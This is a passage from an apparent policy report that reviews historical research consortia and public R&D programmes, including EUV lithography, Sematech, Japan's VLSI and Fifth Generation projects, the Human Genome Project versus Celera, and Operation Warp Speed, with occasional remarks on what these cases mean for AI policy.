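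The dispute was over who would build the commercial version. Nikon and Canon of Japan dominated the lithography market, ASML of the Netherlands was catching up, and the remaining American toolmakers were small. Intel wanted a supplier that could deliver in volume, whatever its nationality. Members of Congress objected to giving publicly developed technology to foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones. In 1999 the Department of Energy let ASML take part after it promised to do research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy components there. Nikon and Canon did not join. Silicon Valley Group, an American toolmaker, also took part, but ASML bought it in 2001.

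ASML became the only company to sell these machines commercially. Developing them took far longer than planned, and ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on the technology, many times what the chipmakers had committed in 1997. Samsung and TSMC began using the machines in volume production in about 2018 and 2019. Intel, which had organised the effort, followed in 2023.

Whether the agreement succeeded depends on its purpose. It preserved a research team that the government had stopped funding, and chipmakers eventually got the machines, but it did not rebuild an American lithography industry. The United States still kept some influence because ASML's machines depend on American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. Washington has used this influence to help keep the machines out of China.

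### How well do the laboratories perform?

The economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner studied the effect of the 1980s laws in *Reinventing Public R&D* (2001). They compared the Department of Energy laboratories' patents with their research spending over time, using universities as a benchmark, and added case studies of individual laboratories. The laboratories had patented much less per research dollar than universities, but gradually caught up after the reforms. Because a rush to patent can produce many worthless patents, Jaffe and Lerner also counted how often later patents cited the laboratories' work. By this measure, quality held steady or improved, whereas the quality of university patents had fallen as their numbers grew. Laboratories with a narrower technical focus did better. This is fairly good evidence that ownership rules change what public laboratories do. It is weaker evidence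 of economic benefit, since many patents never lead to a product and the end of the Cold War was pushing the laboratories towards industry at about the same time.

Reviews of how the Department manages the laboratories have been much more critical. In 1995, Galvin's task force complained that the Department and Congress micromanaged the laboratories and proposed handing them to a non-profit corporation with a private board, but Congress did not do so. Twenty years later, a commission set up by Congress found much the same problem. In the commission's interim report, Cohon and colleagues describe 40 years of studies with strikingly similar criticisms and recommendations that nobody had carried out effectively. They blame a "broken trust" that led officials to control individual transactions rather than set goals and judge results. For example, the law required the Department to review every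 project that laboratory directors funded from their discretionary research budgets, a total of 1,662 projects in fiscal year 2014.

The commission also found that the Department sometimes gave too little direction. Several laboratories can usefully explore a new subject with small projects, and the Department manages mature programmes reasonably well. Between these two stages, however, it often waited too long to give guidance, while the laboratories competed to claim the field. In their final report, Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015) concluded that the laboratories had contributed a great deal but had not realised their full potential.

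Congress ordered competitions that brought new management to Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007, but changing operators did not solve the problem. Lab Manager reports that a National Research Council committee found the change stressful and estimated the added cost at about $100 million. The same committee described intrusive oversight and a breakdown of trust at the weapons laboratories. According to E&E News, the commission's co-chairs testified that relations were better at the laboratories under the Department's Office of Science. Contractors run laboratories in both groups, so contractor operation cannot fully explain the poor relations at the weapons laboratories.

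The Department largely agreed with the commission (Ambrose, 2016, *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*). Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, had already made resetting the Department's relationship with the laboratories a priority. *DOE Says Taking Steps to Improve Federal-Lab Relationship* (Tabirian, 2016) lists new guidance, working groups and long-term plans. Glauthier wrote to Moniz in November 2016 that the progress was pleasing.

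Auditors have worried about the opposite problem, too little oversight. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2019) found that the Department had spent about $193 billion on operating contracts in ten years and had paid out more than 90% of the available performance incentives, while reporting too little about how well contractors controlled costs. Incentives paid out so routinely give contractors little reason to improve. GAO's *Department Of Energy Contracting* found that the Department had not always made sure that contractors audited their subcontractors, and that late audits might prevent it from recovering some improper costs. The Department partly accepted five of GAO's six recommendations, but refused to check independently who owned the subcontractors.

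## Chip and computer consortia in the United States and Japan: Sematech, VLSI and the Fifth Generation

Unlike the two American weapons laboratories, rival companies have no common owner, so they share research only when each expects to gain from it. The members of a research consortium therefore pool work on problems they all face and keep their product designs and most of their research to themselves. Firms call this shared work "precompetitive".

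Chipmaking involves a lot of precompetitive work. Chipmakers buy similar machines from the same suppliers, and without a consortium each would have to test and improve them alone. Japan in the 1970s and the United States in the 1980s both helped rival firms do some of this work together. Japan then tried to build on its success with a national programme in artificial intelligence.

### Japan's VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

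In 1975 Japanese computer makers expected IBM to launch a new line of computers by 1980. These would use very large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs far more components onto each chip. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party thought Japan had too many computer makers to compete with IBM and wanted them to develop the technology together. According to Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, the companies all objected, because they wanted subsidies and the freedom to make their own decisions. Even the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was sceptical, because it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs in 1971 and the partners had gone on competing. The companies gave in because they could not get the subsidies without a joint laboratory.

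Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part in Japan's VLSI project. It cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, of which the government provided 43% as repayable, interest-free loans. The companies pooled only some of the work. About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies, worked in a cooperative laboratory on "common and basic" technology, such as ways to draw very fine circuit patterns. For the applied work, the companies split into two sets, each with its own group of laboratories. These laboratories were scattered among the companies' own sites and exchanged little information.

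The companies argued for half a year about where to put the joint laboratory and for about a year about what it should study. It ended up in a wing of NEC's research centre. Its manager, Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a government laboratory, chose the researchers and made sure that no team came entirely from one company. The managing director, Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official, left the science to Tarui. Nebashi said that all he did for four years was drink with the researchers as often as he could and try to fix whatever they complained about. The companies continued to evaluate their own staff so that the researchers would not feel cut off from their employers. All the researchers returned to their companies when the project ended, and IBM's Japanese subsidiary hired Nebashi.

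By then the project had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines a micrometre wide or less, and had applied for more than 1,000 patents. Researchers from different companies had worked together on only 16% of the inventions. Imports' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80% to about 50%. American firms complained of unfair competition, and in January 1980 MITI agreed to license the patents to them.

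Sakakibara gives most of the credit to the shared laboratory, but also thinks it helped that everyone knew the target and the deadline, and that there were already plenty of promising ideas that needed systematic testing. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, adds that the size of a chip's features then depended almost entirely on the machine that drew them, so the members could concentrate on that machine and ignore how the steps of production affected one another.

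Later chips did not allow this. In the early 2000s Japan had one consortium, MIRAI, to choose new insulating materials and another, Selete, to design transistors that used them. But the choice of material and the design of the transistor depend on each other, so the two consortia ended up doing nearly the same research, even though one purpose of both was to share research costs. They were in the same building, and their researchers learned of each other's results at open seminars and society meetings.

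### Sematech, 1987 to 1996

Japan overtook the United States in chip production in 1985, and many Americans attributed this partly to the VLSI project. Some concluded that their own industry had too many firms. In 1989 an MIT commission called American chipmakers "too fragmented" and urged consolidation, a view that Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) cite but dispute. The American firms did not merge, but 14 of them, with about 80% of the country's chipmaking capacity, had already formed a research consortium called Sematech in August 1987.

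Under American antitrust law, private parties can sue colluding competitors for three times their losses, which discouraged even harmless joint research. (AI companies raised a similar concern in 2026 about cooperating on safety.) The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risk by requiring courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and by limiting damages to actual losses if the venture had registered with the government. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* calls this a partial exemption, because price fixing remained illegal.

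Sematech had a budget of about $200 million a year. The Defense Department, which worried about relying on foreign chips for weapons, paid half. Only American-owned firms could join, and each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at Sematech's site in Austin, Texas, for six months to two and a half years. Sematech could not sell chips and did not limit what members spent on their own research.

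Sematech's members directed its work. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, attended board meetings but was not a member, and Congress limited the Department's power to change the research programme. But DARPA had some influence at the start. Before it released money in 1988, it made Sematech promise to produce a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research.

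Sematech first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, largely on a factory where it would demonstrate advanced production methods. These were close to what the members competed on, so they had reason to guard their own methods. But when they discussed manufacturing problems, many found they had been protecting similar trade secrets, according to GAO, which reviewed Sematech every year for Congress.

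In 1989 an internal Sematech study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a share low enough to threaten the suppliers' survival. Sematech changed course, and by 1991 it was spending about half its budget on outside research, mostly contracts with equipment makers, and using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. Rivals could share research on equipment more easily because they bought it from other firms and all benefited if it worked better. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* notes that about 80% of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

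At first, suppliers that developed equipment with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members both hated this rule. The suppliers needed to sell worldwide to survive, so in 1991 Sematech dropped the ban and instead gave members the right to order first.

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. They had joined to get better ways of making chips and complained that Sematech was now giving grants to equipment companies. Most smaller chipmakers had never joined, because $1 million a year was too much for them. Ten of them told GAO that they had gained little or nothing from Sematech's research, although five of the ten thought it was helping the American industry as a whole.

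Sematech aimed to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected it to achieve only parity with Japan in equipment by then, and Japanese firms still had lower costs because more of their chips came out working. American chipmakers had stopped losing market share, but GAO could not tell how much of this was due to Sematech. The dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips, where Japan was strongest, to microprocessors. In 1994 Sematech said it would give up its federal subsidy, which ended in fiscal 1996. By 1999 it had reorganised as International Sematech and had foreign members.

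### Less duplication or less effort?

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), the best-known study of Sematech, examines how the consortium affected its members' own research spending. It begins with two reasons why rivals might want a consortium. First, a firm has too little reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors will copy. A consortium can commit all of them to pay, so members should spend more on research than before. Second, firms are paying separately to learn the same things. If a consortium lets them pay once, they should spend less.

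In a simplified version of their model, a member's effective research is its own spending plus *θ* times the consortium's budget, where *θ* is how much a dollar of consortium research is worth to that member. Suppose there are 14 equal members, the budget is $200 million, the government pays half, and *θ* is 0.1. Each member gets the equivalent of $20 million of its own research, so together they can cut $280 million of in-house work without learning any less. After paying $100 million in dues, they save $180 million. Taxpayers provide $100 million of this saving, and only $80 million comes from avoiding duplication.

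Irwin and Klenow measured Sematech's effect on its members' research spending using the accounts of 71 American firms classed as semiconductor companies, from 1970 to 1993. Six of the firms had been members. After 1988 members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. They then adjusted for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and changes that affected the whole industry. After these adjustments, membership reduced research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. The members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991. If the reduction was 1.4 points, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without Sematech. That is a cut of about 12% for the members, or 9% of the research spending of all the firms in the sample.

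Irwin and Klenow think members' lower spending supports the second reason, less duplication, and point out that firms have little need of a subsidy to save themselves money. But members would have spent less whether they were learning the same things for less money or leaving the work to others and learning less. Productivity data might have shown which was happening, but productivity varied so much from year to year that the study could not detect any effect. The study also compares members only with non-members, so if Sematech frightened non-members into spending more, members would seem to have cut back even if they had not.

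The original study also contained plain mistakes. Flamm and Wang obtained some of its data and could not reproduce many of the results. One estimate published as −1.04 should have been about −0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors, and all six members were large chipmakers with broad product ranges, unlike most of the firms in the comparison group. When Flamm and Wang compared the members only with similar chipmakers, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates still changed a lot with the method. They tentatively concluded that Sematech reduced members' research spending somewhat.

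They also question whether less duplication has to mean less spending, since two firms that split the cost of preliminary work might start projects that neither would have tried alone.

The most convincing evidence that Sematech was useful is that its members contributed more after the federal subsidy ended than they had before. Firms that were there only for the federal money would have left. The subsidy may still have been useful, since rivals may need help to start cooperating, but the members' increased contributions suggest that the government could have stopped paying sooner.

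### The Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

The VLSI project had helped Japan catch up with IBM, and MITI now wanted to get ahead. In 1982 it started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Most worked at a new research centre called ICOT, on loan from computer companies for about three years each. The government funded the research, and firms were much less keen on the results than they had been on those of the VLSI project.

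The whole project rested on *logic programming*. Instead of spelling out each step the computer should take, the programmer writes down facts and rules, for example that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT planned to build machines that made huge numbers of these inferences in parallel, and to write AI applications to run on them. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, saw logic programming as the link between the two. The plan was elegant, but it made the hardware, the languages and the applications all depend on one idea. The VLSI project had been more cautious, with three of its six teams, led by engineers from three different companies, working on the same problem of how to draw fine patterns.

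Other governments took the Fifth Generation very seriously. Britain started its Alvey programme in response, American companies formed a research consortium called MCC, and the US Defense Department began a large AI programme that included tanks able to navigate on their own.

By June 1992 the Fifth Generation project was "fizzling to a close", according to a New York Times story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. It had missed many of its goals, and the government was offering its software free to anyone, including foreigners. The computer industry had moved away from the direction that looked sensible in 1982. Customers were buying cheap general-purpose machines that improved every year, and according to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. Fuchi acknowledged that the project had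 "failed to achieve such grand goals".

Defenders of the Fifth Generation project judge it as research. ICOT's parallel machines reached 100 million logical inferences a second, and Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, ranked its work with the best in the world. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) credits the project with many results in parallel computing and with training a generation of researchers in subjects that Japan had neglected. Both assessments are sympathetic and come from the field that the project funded, but the training at least is hard to dispute. Even the New York Times story put the number of engineers trained in the hundreds and perhaps thousands.

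Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, go further and argue that the Fifth Generation project never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive, only to do basic research for the benefit of the world. This seems too generous, since even *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, which is favourable to the project, states that MITI started it to boost the country's computer industry. It failed by that standard, but at roughly $40 million a year it looks like decent value as basic research.

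The most useful criticism comes from Warren, another logic programming researcher, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. Warren praises the science but thinks MITI ran ten years of basic research as if it were an industrial development project, fixing its duration, phases, milestones and hardware in advance. This made it hard to change direction. A fixed plan had suited the VLSI project, whose members knew what they had to match and by when, but in 1982 nobody knew how to build an intelligent machine. The plan included almost no work on neural networks, the approach behind today's leading AI models.

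### The state as first customer

A government can also help a new technology by buying it. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959 with their own money. The early chips were too expensive for most commercial products, but the Air Force and NASA needed small, light, reliable electronics for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, and could afford them. In 1962 the government bought nearly all the integrated circuits made by American firms. By 1968 its share had fallen to a little over a third, and the average price had dropped from about $50 to less than $3. The firms kept their factories, designs and secrets, and competed for the orders. The government decided what the chips had to do and paid for ones that worked, so it did not have to guess which firm had the best approach. But it could do this only because it needed the chips itself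 and the firms already knew how to make them.

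## Sequencing the human genome: a public consortium against a private rival

The human genome is the full set of human DNA, a sequence of about three billion chemical letters called *bases*. In 1990 a publicly funded consortium, the Human Genome Project, set out to read all of it and give the results away. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would do the same job faster and sell access. Both projects ended up using the same machines on the same genome, so they offer an unusually close comparison of open and closed research.

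### The public project

The Department of Energy was an early sponsor because Congress had told its predecessors to study how radiation damages genes. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, this research led to the idea that a complete reference sequence would be the best tool for studying that damage. The Department began planning in 1986, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed a year later. Their joint project formally began on 1 October 1990. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes a plan to finish in 2005 at about $200 million a year, with NIH paying twice as much as the Department.

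People often give the project's cost as $3 billion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *human genome project budget* explains that this figure also covers work on diseases, on other organisms such as flies and mice, on new technology and on ethics. Sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the money.

No single laboratory ran the project. NIH gave grants to university centres, the Department of Energy used its national laboratories at Berkeley, Livermore and Los Alamos, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for human sequencing at the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. Germany, France, Japan and later China funded their own laboratories. Each centre listed on a shared website the stretches of DNA it planned to sequence. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, so it could not reserve more than it was likely to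 finish. Centres also agreed to check one another's work for mistakes by reassembling the raw data.

### The Bermuda rule

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis proposed that laboratories post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases online, preferably every day. They had already shared data this way while sequencing a roundworm. Biologists normally kept data private until they published a paper, and the project's earlier rule had allowed a six-month delay.

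Daily release helped the centres avoid duplicating work and made it obvious when one fell behind. The head of the Department of Energy's genome institute later called this "punishment by public humiliation". Daily release also kept the big centres from exploiting the data before others could. NIH could not forbid its grantees to seek patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act gave them the right to own their inventions, but publishing raw sequence immediately made it much harder for anyone to patent it.

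Some scientists opposed the rule. Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist, thought that laboratories needed more than a day to find out whether their machines were working properly. Craig Venter, who then ran a non-profit sequencing institute, also objected to releasing unchecked data. In practice many centres took longer than a day, and in 1997 some released data only every three months.

The German research ministry had promised drug companies three months' privileged access to its scientists' data. In 1997 American officials wrote to the ministry that a country with such a policy was by definition not taking part in the project. By 1998 Germany had exempted its human sequencing group from the policy. The Americans had no authority over a German ministry, but NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and German scientists did not want to be left out.

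### Celera's method and its business

Venter founded Celera in May 1998 with Perkin-Elmer, which made a new sequencing machine that could run around the clock. Celera planned to sequence the genome within three years.

Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so both sides had to break DNA into fragments, read them and use computers to put the sequence back together. The public project first divided the genome into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 bases whose positions it knew, then broke up and reassembled each piece separately. This took extra preparation, but different centres could work on different pieces. Celera skipped that step and broke up the whole genome at once, a method called *whole-genome shotgun* sequencing. It read both ends of many fragments of known length, so its software could estimate how far apart each pair of reads belonged. This method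 risked joining fragments in the wrong places because human DNA contains many near-identical repeats.

Celera meant to make money from subscriptions, licences and patents on a limited number of genes. The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, cites reports that drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. The drug companies knew the public project would release the same sequences within about two years, but did not want to wait. Venter at first offered to publish data every three months. When the public project's scientists complained, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (Kabata and Thaldar 2023, *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*).

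Celera's arrival led to calls for Congress to stop funding the public project. Venter suggested that the public scientists sequence the mouse instead. At a hearing in June 1998 Francis Collins, who led the NIH programme, answered that nothing bound Celera to its promises, and that a change of management or unhappy shareholders could end the data releases. The committee was persuaded that both efforts should continue. Officials at the Department of Energy considered a collaboration with Celera that year, but it came to nothing after the Wellcome Trust found out.

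### How much Celera took from the public data

The public project posted its data online, so Celera could use all of it. Celera's own reads covered the genome about five times over. The company cut the public sequences into evenly spaced, overlapping pieces, which covered the genome nearly three more times. It then assembled these pieces with its own reads.

Three of the public project's leaders, Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had therefore neither produced an independent sequence nor fairly tested its method. They cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way, and their software put nearly all of it back together. When they used the same amount of data in randomly placed pieces, as real sequencing would produce, they got only tiny fragments.

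Celera's scientists replied that chromosome 22 was about 1% of the genome and that most of the public data was much rougher. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues repeated the exercise with all the public data, allowing for errors, and the result was mostly fragments. They credited Celera's paired reads with putting the sequence in order. Half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered stretches of more than 3.56 million bases, while the equivalent figure for the public draft was under 0.27 million.

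Both papers come from interested parties, and both make a valid point. Celera improved the ordering a good deal, but its 2001 paper gave no assembly built from its own data alone, so readers could not tell how well Celera would have done without the public project. Celera's scientists published such an assembly only in 2004 (Istrail and colleagues, *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*). Sharing was also mostly one-way, because Celera's terms barred users from redistributing its data and the public project could not add it to the free databases. A closed programme competing with an open one can therefore use both sets of results.

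On 26 June 2000 the two sides announced their results together at the White House. Celera said it had completed a first assembly, and the public consortium said it had completed a rough draft. Both published in February 2001, and Celera stopped sequencing the human genome. The public project continued until April 2003.

### Did the race speed things up?

Before Celera was announced, the public project planned to deliver a near-perfect sequence in 2005, with no separate draft. In September 1998, four months after Celera's announcement, the project's leaders proposed to finish in 2003 and to produce a "working draft" by the end of 2001 (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*). In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to spring 2000.

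Celera probably deserves much of the credit for the public project's draft. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reports that the public scientists had dismissed Celera's product as a "rough draft" with many holes, then announced one of their own on roughly the same timetable.

Celera is less clearly responsible for the earlier finishing date. NHGRI (1998), the NIH institute in charge, described the new plan as the result of a year and a half of work, so planning began well before Celera existed. Sulston and Waterston had believed since the mid-1990s that the project could beat its 2005 deadline. The March 1999 change followed a successful three-year pilot phase, according to Russo's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*. The public centres also switched to the same Perkin-Elmer machines as Celera, and would have had good reason to buy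 them even without a race.

American spending did not surge, either. Figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory put it at $303.8 million in fiscal 1998, $315.6 million in 1999 and $360.6 million in 2000. The 4% rise in 1999 was the smallest in six years, and the 14% rise in 2000 was about the same as the one in 1998, which Congress had approved before Celera's announcement. The Wellcome Trust did commit more money, but the larger effect of competition from Celera was to consolidate the public consortium. In 1999 the funders concentrated the sequencing in five centres, whose leaders often held weekly phone calls. NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to the three American university centres among them, as Seachrist reported for BioWorld.

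The draft was worse than the sequence the project had originally promised. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2000) expected in March that it would cover 90% of the genome with 99.9% accuracy. That would allow one error in 1,000 bases, ten times the rate accepted in finished sequence, although Maxson Jones and colleagues put the draft's accuracy close to the finished standard. The published version was in about 150,000 separate pieces, and Celera's scientists found an ordering mistake roughly every 70,000 bases. But researchers got most of the genome years earlier than planned, and the public project then fixed many of the draft's flaws. Those flaws would have mattered much more if Congress had ended the project once both sides had a draft.

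### What closed data cost

Celera's 2001 draft included 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6% of all known human genes. Celera restricted their use by contract. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for free in non-commercial research, but users could not pass it on and had to negotiate a licence for any commercial use. The restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 for 1,047 of the genes and in 2003 for the other 635.

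Williams used this to measure how the restrictions affected later research. In her study, revised in 2013, she counted the scientific papers linking each gene to a disease or other trait and checked whether laboratories offered a diagnostic test based on that gene. She first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes |
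|---|---|---|
| Average papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Some evidence of a link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| Well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had matched the public ones, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests. This comparison is unfair to Celera, whose genes were less promising to begin with because the public project had deliberately targeted some genes already known to be medically important. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, the shortfall fell to about 15% of the average for papers and 23% for tests.

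She therefore tried two other comparisons, one of which followed the same genes over time. Once a gene became public, the number of papers published about it each year rose by about 0.11, compared with an average of 0.24 papers a year across all genes. The increase came in the first year and lasted, so researchers had not simply been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended.

The other, most convincing comparison used only Celera's genes. Those that became public in 2002 and those that became public in 2003 had attracted similar amounts of earlier research, so which genes waited the extra year was close to random. The two groups soon drew similar numbers of new papers each year, but the 2003 group still had fewer known links to traits when the data ended in 2009. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restrictions had caused the permanent loss of a full year of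 research.

Overall, she puts the loss at 20 to 30%. Her individual estimates vary more widely, but all show a loss. She also cites a study by Murray and colleagues, which found that scientists cited papers on genetically engineered mice 20 to 40% more after DuPont's restrictions on the mice ended.

### Why the loss lasted

It is surprising that such a short restriction did so much harm, since a company with a good idea for a test could have bought a licence or waited. Williams thinks problems in bargaining with Celera caused the harm. Companies usually negotiated after paying for their research, when they were in a weak position to refuse Celera's price. They also had to explain their idea to a firm that was developing its own genetic products and might copy it. Academics were supposed to be exempt, but one told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate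 students.

Once the restrictions ended, research on these genes continued at a normal pace but from a later start. Each finding builds on earlier ones, so the research would have caught up only if scientists had given these genes extra attention, and they did not.

Williams cautions that some researchers may have switched to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less than research on these genes did. She also took Celera's entry as given, so her estimate leaves out any benefit if the hope of selling data brought the whole genome sooner. That benefit could outweigh the loss. A government could have tried to get both the earlier genome and the later research by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

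That last caveat matters even more for AI, because companies would probably spend far less on training models if they had to give them away. There are other reasons to be careful about applying Williams's percentages to AI. She could compare thousands of genes, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. AI companies also sell access to their models on standard terms, so a customer with an idea for a product rarely has to reveal it in a negotiation.

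Her result is more relevant to what the companies do not sell, such as their training methods and failed experiments. The damage here could be worse than in Celera's case, because outsiders cannot see this knowledge and no public project is about to reproduce it. Outsiders could read Celera's data, and they knew that a public project would make it free to use by 2003.

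## Operation Warp Speed: public money spread over competing vaccine makers

The public genome project competed with Celera, but in the Covid-19 pandemic the American government backed six competing vaccines from private companies and let them keep their science to themselves. It announced the programme, Operation Warp Speed, on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), aiming to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. A new vaccine generally takes ten years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). American regulators authorised their first Covid vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence became public.

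### Three technologies, six vaccines

In early 2020 nobody knew which kind of vaccine would work or which could be manufactured fastest. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, and Matthew Hepburn explained in a New England Journal of Medicine article that the plan was to back two candidates for each of four technologies (excerpted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*). The programme ended up backing six candidates across three technologies. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a candidate needed good early data, a realistic chance of starting large trials between July and November 2020, and a process that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

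All the vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the "spike" protein on the virus's surface. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the spike. A viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus. A protein vaccine contains the spike itself. No vaccine licensed in the United States had used mRNA or a viral vector, but protein vaccines already existed for diseases such as hepatitis B.

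Operation Warp Speed also backed parallel approaches, but they were not fully independent, because all six would have failed if the spike protein had been the wrong target.

The table combines contract values as of March 2021 from the Congressional Research Service with dose counts as of April 2021 from GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

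| Vaccine maker | Technology | Purchase contracts | Doses ordered | Separate development money | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $5.97 billion | 300 million | None | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $4.94 billion | 300 million | $954 million | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | 100 million | $456 million | 27 February 2021 |
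| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 300 million | None listed | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | None listed | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $2.04 billion | 100 million | $31 million | Never |

The two offices disagree in places. GAO found that the government had paid for some development at every company except Pfizer, including AstraZeneca and Novavax. It also says AstraZeneca's $1.2 billion was for the first 100 million doses alone. GAO read the contracts, so its account is probably better.

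The two mRNA vaccines received authorisation within a week of each other, and both were about 95% effective in trials. Neither protein vaccine arrived in time for the main vaccination campaign. Six candidates are too few to prove much, but they suggest that funding a second company with the same technology mainly protected the government against problems at the first company, while funding different technologies protected it against the larger risk that a whole approach would fail or arrive late.

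### Paying for the work or promising to buy

Pfizer took the least from the government. In July 2020 it agreed to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each, and the government would pay only after regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer took no US government money for its trials or factories, although the German government supported its partner, BioNTech.

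Moderna was a much smaller company and needed money sooner. HHS awarded it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development. In August the Defense Department ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and agreed to pay as Moderna reached production milestones, even if regulators had not yet authorised the vaccine. Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if authorisation came by the end of January 2021, which it did. The government also had an option to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each. The other four makers had milestone payments too.

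According to Congressional Research Service figures, the government paid about $19.65 a dose for Moderna's vaccine, including development money, and $19.90 for Pfizer's. But it took much more risk with Moderna, because it would have lost what it had already paid if the vaccine had failed.

Both deals were forms of *advance purchase commitment*, a promise to buy a product before it exists. Suppose a company must spend $500 million on a factory and doses before its trial ends, and the vaccine has a 40% chance of working. If the company expects to sell $1 billion worth of a successful vaccine, its expected income is $400 million, so it should wait for the trial results before it builds. A promise to buy $1.95 billion worth raises the expected income to $780 million, so it makes sense to build at once. A promise like the one to Pfizer therefore removes the risk that nobody will buy a working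 vaccine, but the company still loses its $500 million if the vaccine fails. Milestone payments can shift that risk to the state too.

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in 2004 for medicines that poor countries need but cannot pay much for. Their version caps the price, so that a company that wins the order cannot exploit its monopoly. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) examines how the idea has worked in practice. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation offered $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing more than a million children a year. The offer led to only one new vaccine, but manufacturers greatly increased production of existing ones, and by 2020 there was enough for 50 million children a year.

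The evidence that these promises expand production is better than the evidence that they lead to inventions. Nagar and colleagues think Operation Warp Speed's orders, which they put at $29.2 billion, probably sped up research. But they are cautious because demand for a Covid vaccine was enormous anyway and the companies were building on decades of publicly funded science.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

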